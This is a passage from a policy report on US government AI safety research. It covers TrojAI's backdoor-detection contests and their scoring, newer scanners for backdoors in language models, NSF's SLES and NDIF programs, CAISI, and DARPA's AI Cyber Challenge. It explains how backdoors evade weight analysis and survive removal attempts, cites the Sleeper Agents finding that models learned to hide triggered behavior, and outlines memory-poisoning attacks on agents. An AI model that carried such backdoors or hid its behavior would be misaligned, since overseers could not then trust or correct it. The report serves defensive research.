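The program produced 19,264 trained models in 27 sets, and about half of the models had backdoors. NIST published part of each set and identified which of those models had backdoors, so that teams could develop their detectors. It kept a test set hidden, and usually also a second set, called the holdout, to check the results on the test set. In June 2020 there were 1,000 public models, plus 100 in the test set and 100 in the holdout.

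Teams uploaded their detectors as programs, and NIST ran them on its own machines with no internet connection. A public leaderboard showed each score, and a team could submit again about 12 hours later. NIST had considered giving teams the test models, but researchers could then have examined them by hand, and IARPA wanted a detector that works without an expert's help.

The early rounds used image classifiers. Text models followed in 2021, object detectors in 2022, and then game-playing agents, malware detectors and, in 2024, large language models. NIST also published fewer example models over time, to push teams toward methods that need little data. It provided 12 example models for the April 2024 language model round.

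### Finding a backdoor in the weights

One approach looks for traces of the backdoor in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, without running the model at all.

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, looked for backdoors in the last layer of an image classifier, which has a row of weights for each label. If a backdoor works on every image, the classifier must assign the attacker's chosen label to any image that carries the trigger, so the weights in that label's row tend to have an unusually large sum. Suppose the rows for five labels add up to 9, 10, 10, 11 and 24. A standard outlier test divides the gap between the largest value and its neighbor by the full range, which gives (24 − 11) / (24 − 9) = 0.87. For five values, this is high enough to treat 24 as an outlier and its label as suspicious.

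Most teams calculated statistics for each layer of many clean and backdoored models, then trained an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart. This method is very fast. For example, the Berkeley institute's detector checked all the models in one malware round in about ten minutes.

This method requires labeled models and gives only a probability, so an agency that uses it to reject a vendor's model can't show the vendor what is wrong with the model. Large models are also harder to check because an attacker can spread the backdoor over many tiny changes.

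### Reconstructing the trigger

The other approach, trigger inversion, uses the model's behavior to search for a possible trigger. The detector starts with clean pictures of stop signs and a random patch. It adjusts the patch until the model labels every patched picture "speed limit sign", while keeping the patch as small as possible. It then repeats this for other labels. Most wrong labels need a large patch. If a tiny one is enough for a particular label, someone may have trained the model to respond to it. An investigator can then test the patch on new pictures.

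This searching is slow because a classifier with 100 labels has 9,900 pairs of true and false labels to try. In the first object detection round, existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model, but NIST allowed ten minutes. A Purdue University group on Peraton's team cut the scanning time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early.

A clean model can also have a trigger that nobody planted. If a model relies on grass to recognize cows, a patch of grass may make it mistake other animals for cows. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans", and they caused false alarms throughout the program. They are still worth finding, since an attacker can exploit them too.

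Text is harder to search than images because a detector can adjust a pixel slightly but not a word. The Purdue group got around this by searching over weighted mixtures of all the words in the vocabulary, then gradually forcing each mixture toward a single word.

For large language models, the group looked for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. For example, a backdoor might make a model answer "Michael! He is the best!" After training on that sentence many times, the model tends to complete it whenever it is given the first word, even after an unrelated prompt. The group's scanner, BAIT, tries every item in the vocabulary as a possible first word and checks whether the model keeps generating text with unusual confidence. If it does, BAIT has probably found the planted sentence, although it hasn't identified the trigger.

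### Scoring a probability

For each model, a detector gave a probability *p* that the model had a backdoor. TrojAI at first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which is the average penalty over all the models. The penalty is −ln(*p*) if the model has a backdoor and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't, so a lower score is better.

A detector that gives every model a 50% probability of being backdoored has a cross-entropy loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, regardless of how many are backdoored. The target in the early rounds was half that, 0.345. Giving a 99% probability to a backdoored model results in a loss of only 0.01 for that model, but giving the same probability to a clean model results in a loss of 4.61.

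Suppose two detectors reach the same verdicts on ten models, nine right and one wrong. One is always 99% confident, so its average loss is (9 × 0.01 + 4.61) / 10 = 0.47, which misses the target. The other is always 90% confident. Its loss is 0.105 for each correct verdict and 2.30 for the mistake, so its average is 0.33, which meets the target.

This penalty for overconfidence is reasonable if people will act on the probabilities. But teams spent a lot of time adjusting their detectors' confidence, which did nothing to improve detection, and many just capped it. An Indiana University detector in the August 2020 round scored badly even though it ranked models fairly well. Its cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times worse than answering 50% every time.

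TrojAI later made AUC (area under the curve) its main score. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability of having a backdoor than a randomly chosen clean model. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUC measures only how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones, so a detector that gives 61% to every backdoored model and 60% to every clean one has a perfect AUC. That is fine for comparing research methods, but an agency with one downloaded model has nothing to rank it against. The agency needs a trustworthy probability or a tested cutoff, so the original score was closer to what a user would want.

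### Results by round

The table gives the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in selected rounds. A dash means they list none.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, August 2020 | – | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | – | 0.95 |
| Three language tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
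| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

The most informative comparison is between the two object detection rounds. The first used two model designs and one dataset, and weight analysis did as well as trigger inversion. The second used a wider variety of designs and datasets. Trigger inversion did almost as well as before, but the best weight analysis score fell to 0.75, and another weight detector, which had scored 0.96 in the first round, did barely better than guessing. Classifiers trained on weights apparently learn what a backdoor looks like in one family of models and don't generalize to others.

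Detectors also struggled in the network traffic round, scoring only about 0.7 even though the models were small by current standards. They scored about the same in an August 2024 round on Windows malware.

The perfect score on language models came from a hidden test of only 12 models. If six had backdoors, a random ranking would be perfect once in 924 tries, so the score was probably not luck. BAIT also scored 1.00 on its first attempt at a revised version of the round, without any tuning. But every backdoor in the round linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response, and NIST had kept only those that worked more than 95% of the time.

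Evaluators later ran the four perfect detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst were roughly as good as guessing. Less reliable backdoors matter because an attacker may not need a trigger that always works. If a million people use a model, a trigger that works a tenth of the time is enough. Then in October 2024, NIST opened a round with 136 hidden language models, and the detectors scored below 0.6.

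Half the test models had backdoors, a far higher share than anyone should expect in practice. Suppose an agency scans 10,000 public models, of which 10 have backdoors, with a detector that catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. The detector would flag 9 backdoored models and about 500 clean ones. Someone would then have to investigate them all, which is a good reason to prefer detection methods that produce a trigger to test.

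TrojAI researchers tried their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks. This is mildly reassuring for image models but provides little evidence about language models, where the detectors are weakest.

### What the repeated contest added

A team that gets a score every 12 hours can fit its detector to hidden models by keeping whichever changes raise the score. NIST looked for this in the February 2021 image round by running submissions on the public, test and holdout models. Several detectors did much better on the public models than on the hidden ones, so they had overfitted their training data. They did not do noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout, which suggests that no team had fitted its detector to the test set through repeated scoring.

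However, NIST made the holdout models the same way as the test models, so a team that learned NIST's habits, such as how it usually trained models or designed triggers, would do equally well on both. To check for that, NIST tested the detectors from each of three image rounds on the other two rounds' models. Several of the Purdue group's December 2020 detectors also worked on the August models, but none worked well on the February 2021 models. SRI's February detectors did poorly on both earlier sets.

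The teams learned patterns common to a round's models rather than peculiarities of its particular test models. Some teams improved with practice. The Purdue group's February 2021 detectors did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on the December ones.

If TrojAI had stopped after August 2020, backdoor detection in image classifiers would have looked nearly solved, with an AUC of 0.91. Later rounds showed which methods still worked on different models. They also let IARPA correct its own mistakes, including its choice of score. Such corrections would have been harder to make in a prize competition.

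Collecting the teams' software was at least as valuable as repeating the contest. Evaluators could run old detectors on new models, which is how they discovered the less reliable backdoors. They could also combine detectors from different teams. In ten of the first eleven rounds, a combination beat the best single entry, although the gains were less consistent on holdout models.

The format had drawbacks. Teams put much of their effort into tuning for the current round, and research code often broke on NIST's machines. Reese and colleagues also admit they had hoped for more participation from outside researchers, who could enter the contest but weren't paid to.

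The models remain available for further research. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) also released 28,235 models that were never used in a round, more than in the official sets, with a warning that some are poorly trained.

### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away a compromised model is expensive, and theoretical work suggests that a skilled attacker could make a backdoor practically undetectable. IARPA therefore extended the program in 2022 to include removing backdoors, and ran removal contests in 2024.

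It scored them by "fidelity", which multiplies the share of the attack that the method eliminates by the share of normal performance that the model keeps. If a trigger's success rate drops from 100% to 20% and accuracy drops from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

On image classifiers, SRI scored above 0.9. Its method corrects the model's internal activity each time the model runs, so it blocks the backdoor without removing it from the weights.

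The results on language models were much worse. The best entry scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time. The example program NIST gave teams as a template scored 0.45. Scores this high are possible with little progress because the test included clean models, which the attack part of the formula counts as full successes. Another entry cut the triggers' success rate to about 40%, but the models then scored only 25% on a general knowledge test with four answer choices per question, the same as guessing.

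Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor "is an unsolved scientific problem". Defenders can weaken a backdoor but can't be certain that it is gone. Ordinary safety training isn't dependable either. In the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, which Reese and colleagues review, planted behavior survived this training, and adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers better and hide the behavior.

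### Backdoors in large language models, 2025–2026

Since the contest ended, researchers have made progress in detecting backdoors in language models, mainly simple ones. In 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published Trigger in the Haystack, which describes a scanner that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal. Language models memorize some of their training data, including poisoned examples, so the scanner has a model generate text without a prompt and searches the output for triggers.

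*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also found working triggers in most of six models trained to write insecure code on cue. This is a better result than a perfect score on TrojAI's 12 models because it covers more models and more than one kind of backdoor. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would flag none of 13 about a quarter of the time.

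The method also depends on the trigger appearing in the generated text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor is triggered by a user's obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter, rather than by a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated passages was related to the backdoor. The passages were short and this was not a test of the whole scanner, but the result suggests that memorization reveals a password-like trigger much more readily than a thematic one.

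Another option is to compare a customized model with the original. TrojAI's evaluators found that backdoors were much easier to detect when a clean source model was available, because a detector could examine only the changes. Researchers are now applying this idea to language models, as in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). This method suits companies that adapt a model they trust, but it can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

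A backdoor may be easier to detect while it is active. TrojAI's evaluators trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers of a model's internal activity, on 40 language models. The typical probe distinguished active from inactive backdoors almost perfectly, usually by the fourth of the model's 32 layers. However, training the probes required examples of the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes probes trained without such examples that still had an AUC above 0.99, but on models that researchers had deliberately trained to defect. Nobody knows whether a backdoor planted by a careful attacker would be as easy to detect. Probes also work only while the model is running, so they can't help a buyer decide whether to accept it beforehand.

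None of this work has reached the scale of frontier models. TrojAI's largest model had 9 billion parameters (weights), and the largest model Microsoft tested had 14 billion.

AI agents can be attacked in ways that scanning a model's weights cannot detect. An agent may keep notes from earlier tasks, and Reese and colleagues describe an attack that plants malicious records in those notes through ordinary conversation. The agent later retrieves a record and follows it. The model could still pass every test TrojAI devised, because the attack does not change it.

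## National Science Foundation grants, shared infrastructure and CAISI

IARPA chose the problem that every TrojAI team worked on, and NIST tested the results. NSF usually leaves more of the choice of problem and the testing to researchers. Two of its investments bear directly on AI safety. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) pays teams, mostly at universities, to find ways to show that a system containing machine learning is safe. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free service that lets researchers experiment on the internals of language models too large for their own machines.

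### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

Open Philanthropy, a private grantmaker with a long-standing interest in AI risk (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), gave NSF $5 million for SLES. That equals a quarter of the $20 million NSF planned to award over fiscal 2023 and 2024. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered up to $800,000 over three years for smaller projects and up to $1.5 million over four years for larger ones.

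NSF ran the peer review and chose the winners. The donors, who also included the foundation Good Ventures, had no vote. They could observe, read unsigned reviews and receive the grantees' reports, but their employees couldn't join a proposal even as unpaid collaborators. The donors probably had more influence over the subject of the call. It lists "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures to prevent, a worry that was much more common in 2023 among AI safety researchers than among engineers who build safe vehicles.

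Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system, name the conditions under which it would hold, and plan a test. Any claim that a system was safe needed "rigorous evidence" from mathematical proof, experiments or both. NSF excluded projects that would improve safety only by making a model more accurate. It also excluded defenses against attackers, which DARPA was already funding through GARD.

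One of the winning projects, at the University of Pennsylvania, has "conformal" in its title. Conformal prediction is a good example of such evidence. Suppose a delivery robot predicts where a pedestrian will be one second from now. Its developers measure the errors in 99 past predictions and rank them from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 0.8 meters, the robot treats everything within 0.8 meters of its next prediction as possibly occupied. The pedestrian will be inside that circle at least 90% of the time.

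If the next case resembles the past ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90. In general, for *n* past errors and an accepted failure rate α, the radius is the past error whose rank is (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds however bad the prediction model is, because a worse model produces a larger circle.

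The guarantee depends on the next case resembling the past ones. If the developers collected their 99 cases in dry weather and the pavement is now icy, the guarantee no longer holds, and the robot cannot tell this from the calculation. NSF was therefore sensible to require applicants to state their assumptions about the environment. The 90% also applies to a single prediction. Over 20 independent predictions, the chance that the pedestrian stays inside every circle is only 12%.

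The first round gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, according to NSF. Most concern physical systems. A University of Virginia team is testing self-driving software on rare but realistic scenarios and repairing what fails. A Princeton team is building a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes when necessary. Virginia Tech and Berkeley are working mainly on power systems.

The University of Illinois and the University of South Carolina are extending an older design called Simplex. In a Simplex aircraft, a complicated controller normally flies the plane, and a monitor switches to a simple, proven controller before the aircraft reaches a state from which the simple one couldn't recover. Some AI control researchers propose a similar arrangement for language models, with a weaker but trusted model checking a stronger one. This is harder with language models because engineers can calculate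 which positions and speeds an aircraft can recover from, but nobody can do the same for an agent with access to a company's email.

Only two of the 11 projects are clearly about generative AI. A Harvard team is looking for theoretical guarantees that systems like ChatGPT won't stray from their intended behavior, and a team from UCLA and Illinois is developing ways to verify and enforce safety constraints on AI that generates sequences. NSF issued the call three months after ChatGPT's release, so it was early to expect more projects on generative AI.

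By February 2025, the researchers themselves were concerned that most SLES investigators came from control theory, formal verification and related fields, so Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania organized a workshop that brought them together with specialists in language models and learning theory. The resulting *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes the limits of existing methods. Testing gives no formal guarantee. Formal verification does, but it has serious difficulty with large systems and often can't handle properties that nobody can write as a formula, such as "there is a child in the picture". Software that monitors a system in operation usually has no correct answer to compare against.

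The participants didn't settle on one definition of safety. Some meant that a drone never hits the ceiling, others that it withstands an attacker, and others that the people around it can tell what it will do. One of their examples connects safety to interpretability, because it holds that a model that gives the correct prediction for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. None of the guarantees above would detect such a model while conditions stay the same. For example, the circle around the pedestrian is equally valid whether the robot tracks the person or the person's shadow.

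### What a researcher sends to the National Deep Inference Fabric

NDIF deals with a more practical obstacle, the amount of memory that large models require. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill about 810 gigabytes, so a laboratory needs at least eleven of the usual 80-gigabyte chips just to load the model.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 61% studied models that scored below 40% on a standard multiple-choice exam where guessing gets 25%, although far better open models were available. They attribute much of this to cost and engineering. Free computing is unlikely to move all of this research to larger models, because experiments run faster on small ones and their mechanisms may be easier to trace.

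In 2024 NSF awarded $9 million to Northeastern University to build NDIF. Its director is David Bau, who had earlier helped develop network dissection.

In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a researcher writes a few lines of Python that give a small Llama model the prompt "The truth is the". The code sets the activity of three neurons in a middle layer to 10 at the last word of the prompt, and the model then produces "lie" instead of "truth". By adding one setting to the code, the researcher can run the experiment on NDIF instead of their own machine.

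NNsight, a free software library, translates the researcher's code into what its developers call an intervention graph, which lists the operations to perform and the points in the model where each one reads or changes a value. The researcher's computer sends this graph over the network as a short text file. NDIF's servers keep the model loaded and run the operations as part of its normal computation. The researcher gets back only the values marked for saving, such as the next word or a single number per prompt. The changes last for one run, so many people can use the same copy of the model at once without interfering with each other.

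Sharing large models through NDIF saves researchers time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed a standard experiment, swapping internal activity from one prompt into another, on models with 125 million to 66 billion weights. The time to load a model grew almost in proportion to its size on an ordinary research cluster but was negligible on NDIF. Running the experiment remotely added a roughly fixed delay, which was shorter than the loading time saved for models of about 3 billion weights and up.

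They also compared NDIF with Petals, a volunteer network that spreads a large model over many people's computers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text generation. NDIF was much faster when researchers changed the model's internal activity, because with Petals they have to download that activity, edit it and send it back.

Anthropic had built a similar internal tool, Garçon, by 2021, but each user needed a separate copy of the model because Garçon ran whatever code the user supplied. NDIF gives universities a kind of tool that company researchers already had, and makes it cheaper to share.

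### NDIF's cost, users and limits

HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* lists the award as running from May 2024 to April 2028. NSF initially committed $1.6 million and had raised that to $6.2 million by August 2025, leaving $2.8 million of the announced $9 million to come from later budgets. The award is a cooperative agreement rather than a grant. The full cost to taxpayers is higher than $9 million because the project uses chips in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois that NSF pays for separately.

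Anyone with a US research or educational affiliation, or a collaborator who has one, can use the service for free, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. The software is free worldwide. A browser version lets people run experiments without writing code, which could matter to the linguists and social scientists NSF hopes to attract. NDIF counts 32 papers that used its tools and appeared at the main machine learning and language conferences. It asks authors to email when they publish, so the count may be low. The number is respectable for a young service, but it doesn't show how many of the studies needed a model too large for a laptop.

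European researchers thought the idea worth copying. *eDIF* (2025) describes a feasibility study for a similar service, with technical advice from Bau's team.

NDIF's most serious limit is that it can host only models with published weights, so it offers no access to the internals of Claude or GPT models. It lists various sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that a company could run the same software on its own servers and keep its weights secret, because researchers submit experiments and receive only selected results. That would solve a problem for AI Forge, whose interpretability teams may otherwise get only finished text from the companies. But a company might reasonably worry that outsiders could learn enough from a model's internal activity to imitate the model or defeat its safeguards.

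NSF has put far more money into building open models than into studying them. It is contributing $75 million, and the chip company NVIDIA $77 million, to an Allen Institute for AI project to build open models for science, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). NSF's share is more than eight times the NDIF award. The two investments complement each other, because companies that publish a model's weights usually keep its training data secret, and without that data it's hard to study how a model memorizes or how poisoned files affect it. NSF also runs a pilot of shared computing for AI research in general, the National AI Research Resource. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that the pilot has supported more than 600 research teams since 2024.

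### What a grant buys that a DARPA contract doesn't

SLES and AI Forge fund the same sort of people on very different terms. A small SLES grant provides about $267,000 a year for three years, while an AI Forge project in the first cycle could cost up to $1.5 million over 12 months. The SLES grant gives a doctoral student time to do most of a dissertation, even if the first idea fails. AI Forge pays for more people to work on something they already know how to start.

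Applicants also have more say in what they study under NSF. The SLES call set a theme, and each team chose its own system and definition of safety, whereas AI Forge applicants pick from a list of problems that companies and security agencies agreed on beforehand. A university could submit any number of SLES proposals. A program officer and usually three to ten outside experts read each one, and NSF aims to give an answer within six months.

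Peer review is also biased, because experts tend to prefer work they recognize. SLES called for evidence in the form of proofs and specifications, and it mostly drew researchers who already wrote them. A DARPA program manager who noticed this in the first year could have recruited a language-model team, but NSF waited for a workshop.

NSF grantees can publish without asking permission, and foreign students can work on most projects. Field teams in DARPA's SABER program need clearances and permission to publish. Other DARPA programs can be more open, and GARD released its tools publicly, but NSF grantees know from the start that they can publish their results. NSF also pays for training. NDIF's award includes courses and workshops, developed with a network of 63 universities and colleges, for people who will never work in an AI laboratory.

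SLES lacks a common test. Each team defines safety for its own system and checks its own work, so nobody can say which of the 11 approaches is best, or whether any of them would hold up against someone trying to make it fail. DARPA didn't let GARD's defense teams evaluate themselves. IARPA's tests on hidden models showed that detectors with excellent scores in one round could be close to useless in another, which the teams might not have discovered on their own. At the 2025 workshop, participants asked for shared benchmarks or competitions. NSF could pay for an independent evaluator without dictating what anyone studies, and a tenth of the SLES budget, $2 million, would probably have been enough to try it.

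### CAISI since 2025

CAISI tests models and doesn't run a grant program of its own. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganized and renamed it. The House Science Committee lists the six tasks Lutnick gave it:

- act as the AI companies' main contact in government for testing and research
- evaluate risks to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, using unclassified methods
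- lead evaluations of American and adversary AI systems
- work with other agencies on evaluations
- make voluntary agreements with companies
- help NIST write guidelines and keep the United States dominant in international standards

The list does not include paying outside scientists, so CAISI contributes to research mostly indirectly, through AI Forge, its evaluation methods, and its part in public attack contests.

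The center's latest name change has little to do with its work. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of an era of "super intelligence".

CAISI has a small budget. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in fiscal 2024. NIST's estimated 2025 funding for core AI research, including CAISI's, was less than a tenth of NSF's.

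Testing and research serve different purposes. Suppose CAISI asks a new model 200 times for help with a dangerous chemical, and the model gives useful help three times. The developer can act on that result within days. But the test doesn't show why the model usually refused but sometimes complied, or whether a fix would remove the knowledge or just make it harder to reach. CAISI also has to test again when the next model comes out. A research grant might produce a method that works on every later model, or nothing for four years.

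Research funding and government testing are each more useful when the other exists. TrojAI is the best example, because NIST's evaluators kept finding cases that broke the detectors, and researchers learned from these what to work on next. CAISI could do the same for frontier models if it shared the failures it finds with researchers. But its access depends on voluntary agreements, and a company may be less willing to sign one if it expects university researchers to work on its model's embarrassing failures.

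### NSF's budget and the terminated grants

NSF had about $9.06 billion in fiscal 2025. The White House requested $3.9 billion for fiscal 2026, a cut of 57%, but Congress enacted about $8.75 billion in January 2026, 3% less than the year before.

The request would have cut AI less than most subjects. The White House proposed to reduce funding for NSF's core AI research by a quarter, so AI's share of the agency's budget would have risen from about 6% to more than 10%. Work like SLES could still have been affected by the deeper cuts elsewhere, because it drew on control theory and formal methods, which NSF supports largely through other programs. A university that loses half its NSF money in mathematics and engineering will also train fewer people who can do this research.

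A budget request can do harm even if Congress rejects it. For the first months of fiscal 2026, NSF's program officers couldn't know whether they would have $9 billion or $4 billion, which made it hard to promise anyone four years of support. NDIF is exposed to this uncertainty because NSF pays it in installments and its agreement lasts until April 2028, well past the end of fiscal 2027.

Terminations were a more direct threat. Beginning in April 2025, NSF ended more than 1,500 existing grants, mainly ones it associated with diversity efforts or the study of misinformation. AI safety wasn't a target, but the administration also stopped NSF grants at Harvard and UCLA that year in disputes with the universities, and both had teams in the first SLES round. Federal courts later ruled against the government in both cases. Before the terminations, researchers had generally assumed that a grant was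 safe as long as they did the work. The main advantage of a grant over a DARPA contract is that it is less likely to be stopped halfway, and that advantage is smaller than it was in 2023.

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", the administration's newest AI body, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The new body doesn't change the budget, so any research money would have to come from Congress or an existing agency. Clayton could redirect a little money, since IARPA is part of his office.

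### Whether companies and philanthropies already cover it

SLES and NDIF together come to $29 million in planned awards over several years. Private funders can easily match that. In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in outside grants for research on the safety of very advanced AI. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy opened a call for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on it over five months, twice what NSF planned for all of SLES.

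The companies' own research is probably larger still, but they don't publish comparable figures. If one company has 50 interpretability researchers, each costing $1 million a year in salary and computing, it spends $50 million a year on that subject alone. Its researchers can also examine the internals of the newest models, which no NSF grantee can do. Someone who cares only about understanding frontier models could fairly conclude that another $10 million from NSF would make little difference.

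The SLES researchers argue that safety is hard to turn into revenue, so industry gives it lower priority and government should fund it. Like DARPA's claim, this is too strong in general, because companies that sell agents have commercial reasons to make them reliable. The argument is stronger for results that help everyone equally, including competitors. No company has much reason to maintain a free service that lets outsiders examine other companies' models, or to pay for a proof technique that power utilities will use in ten years.

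The other good reason is independence from companies and from any single donor. A company decides which of its findings to publish. A philanthropy can fund its critics, but much of this field has depended on one donor, and laboratories would close if that donor changed its mind. Open Philanthropy apparently saw some value in NSF's involvement, because it gave NSF $5 million that it could have awarded directly. In return, it got NSF's peer review and a group of control theorists who might never have applied to a foundation concerned with AI risk.

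In early 2025 the Federation of American Scientists' *Securing American AI Leadership* urged the White House to start a national initiative on explainability, modeled on the Human Genome Project. DARPA would lead the research, NSF would fund universities, NIST would set standards and companies would share their models. The paper also recommended several years of steady appropriations and argued that a modest public investment could attract a lot of private money. A few months later, the AI Action Plan adopted part of this proposal when it called for the DARPA-led program that became AI Forge.

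The comparison with the genome is awkward because the genome was one fixed object and everyone could tell when the sequence was finished, whereas AI models keep changing and the field has no agreed test of an explanation. The stronger part of the proposal is its call for common tasks, open datasets and agreed measures of whether an explanation is right. These would remain useful after any particular model is replaced, and they would help the companies' own researchers, who also have trouble telling a true explanation from a convincing one.

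## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year prize competition

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) ran from 2023 to 2025 and offered prizes for AI systems that could find and fix software security flaws without human help. The contest didn't study the safety of AI models, but this report includes it because it is the best-documented recent federal prize in AI, and because its organizers could check most of the results automatically, which nobody can yet do for explanations of a model.

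### Stages, money and finalists

DARPA ran the contest with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) because hospitals, like banks and utilities, depend on open-source software. DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, the earlier contest used simplified programs on an artificial computer platform. AIxCC used real open-source code and required the finalists to publish their systems.

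Forty-two teams entered, and seven advanced from the semifinal, held at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024. DARPA (2024) awarded each of the seven $2 million. A year later, the top three in the final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The call for entries, which Granted AI reproduces, offered $29.5 million in all, including $7 million for small businesses in the first phase. On those figures, DARPA planned to pay out about 70% of the money before the final. Finalists had $2 million for a year's work even if they won nothing more, so they took much less risk than entrants in a prize competition usually do.

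Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final, or $50,000 per team, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). During the scored round, each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

The seven finalists differed widely in how much they relied on language models. Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, ran several independent bug finders and eight patching agents in parallel, hoping each would catch something the others missed. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, split the work into small fixed steps and used mid-priced models only where ordinary tools were not enough. Theori, a team from the United States and South Korea, let its agents direct most of the work. The academic team all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain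 (Fuzzing Brain for short) had AI write more than 90% of its code. Shellphish built 53 components, 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on traditional testing tools, and Lacrosse had several language models check one another's judgments.

### What counted as a flaw and a fix

The final opened on June 26, 2025 and ran for about 143 hours. The fullest account is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a paper presented at the USENIX Security conference, whose authors include contest organizers and members of three finalist teams, including the winning team.

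The organizers set 48 scored tasks, based on 24 open-source projects that ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. They planted 63 flaws. Most were new flaws modeled on old ones, because a language model might have memorized the old flaws and their fixes in training. The systems had to search a whole project in 16 tasks and examine a proposed change to the code in the other 32.

A flaw counted only if a system supplied an input that made the program crash. The organizers ran special test versions of the software, which stop when the program does something dangerous, such as reading memory it shouldn't. This rule prevented arguments about whether a flaw was real, but it excluded flaws that cause no crash, such as one that lets a login page accept the wrong password.

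DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives up to 2 points for proving a flaw and up to 6 for fixing it. A system could also earn up to 1 point for judging whether a warning from another tool was correct. These values fell steadily with time, to half by the deadline:

time multiplier = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

A system could earn more points by submitting a "bundle" that linked the proof, patch and warning for the same flaw. It earned up to 7 points for a correct bundle and lost points for a wrong one.

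Finally, DARPA multiplied the total for each task by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of the system's submissions that were accurate. DARPA did this to stop teams from submitting guesses until one worked.

### One task, from code change to accepted patch

For example, a developer might add picture captions to a software library for photos, using code that mishandles some of them. The organizers' server would send each competing system the library, the proposed change, tools for building and testing the software, and a deadline 12 hours away.

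In a typical system, a language model reads the change and suggests what might go wrong. Here it flags the caption code as a possible source of a bug and writes a short program that produces photo files with unusual captions. Another part of the system then makes thousands of random variations of these files and feeds them to the library, a technique called fuzzing. After three hours, one of the files causes a crash. The system submits it, and the server confirms the crash by running the library on the file. With nine of the 12 hours left, the time multiplier is 0.875, so the proof earns 1.75 points.

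Next, a patching agent reads the crash report, looks up the surrounding code and drafts a fix. The system rebuilds the library with the fix and tests it on the same file. The library still crashes, so the agent reads the error and drafts a different fix. The second fix works, and the system submits it at the six-hour mark, when a patch is worth 4.5 points.

The server applies the patch, rebuilds the library and tests its normal functions. After the deadline, the organizers run a harder check by replaying every crashing file that they or any team produced for the same flaw. If another team has found a different kind of caption that triggers the flaw and the patch doesn't stop it, the patch scores nothing. The rules also forbid editing the tests or removing so much code that the feature disappears along with the flaw.

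In this case the patch works. The system has bundled it with the proof, which adds half their combined value, or 3.125 points, for a total of 9.375. All three submissions were accurate, so there is no deduction.

If the system had also submitted one useless patch, *r* would be 3/4 and the score would be almost unchanged, at 9.34. With nine useless patches, *r* would be 3/12 and the score would fall to 6.4. That penalty is mild, given that a maintainer who had to read nine bad patches to get one good one would probably stop reading.

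### Flaws found, flaws fixed and the cost

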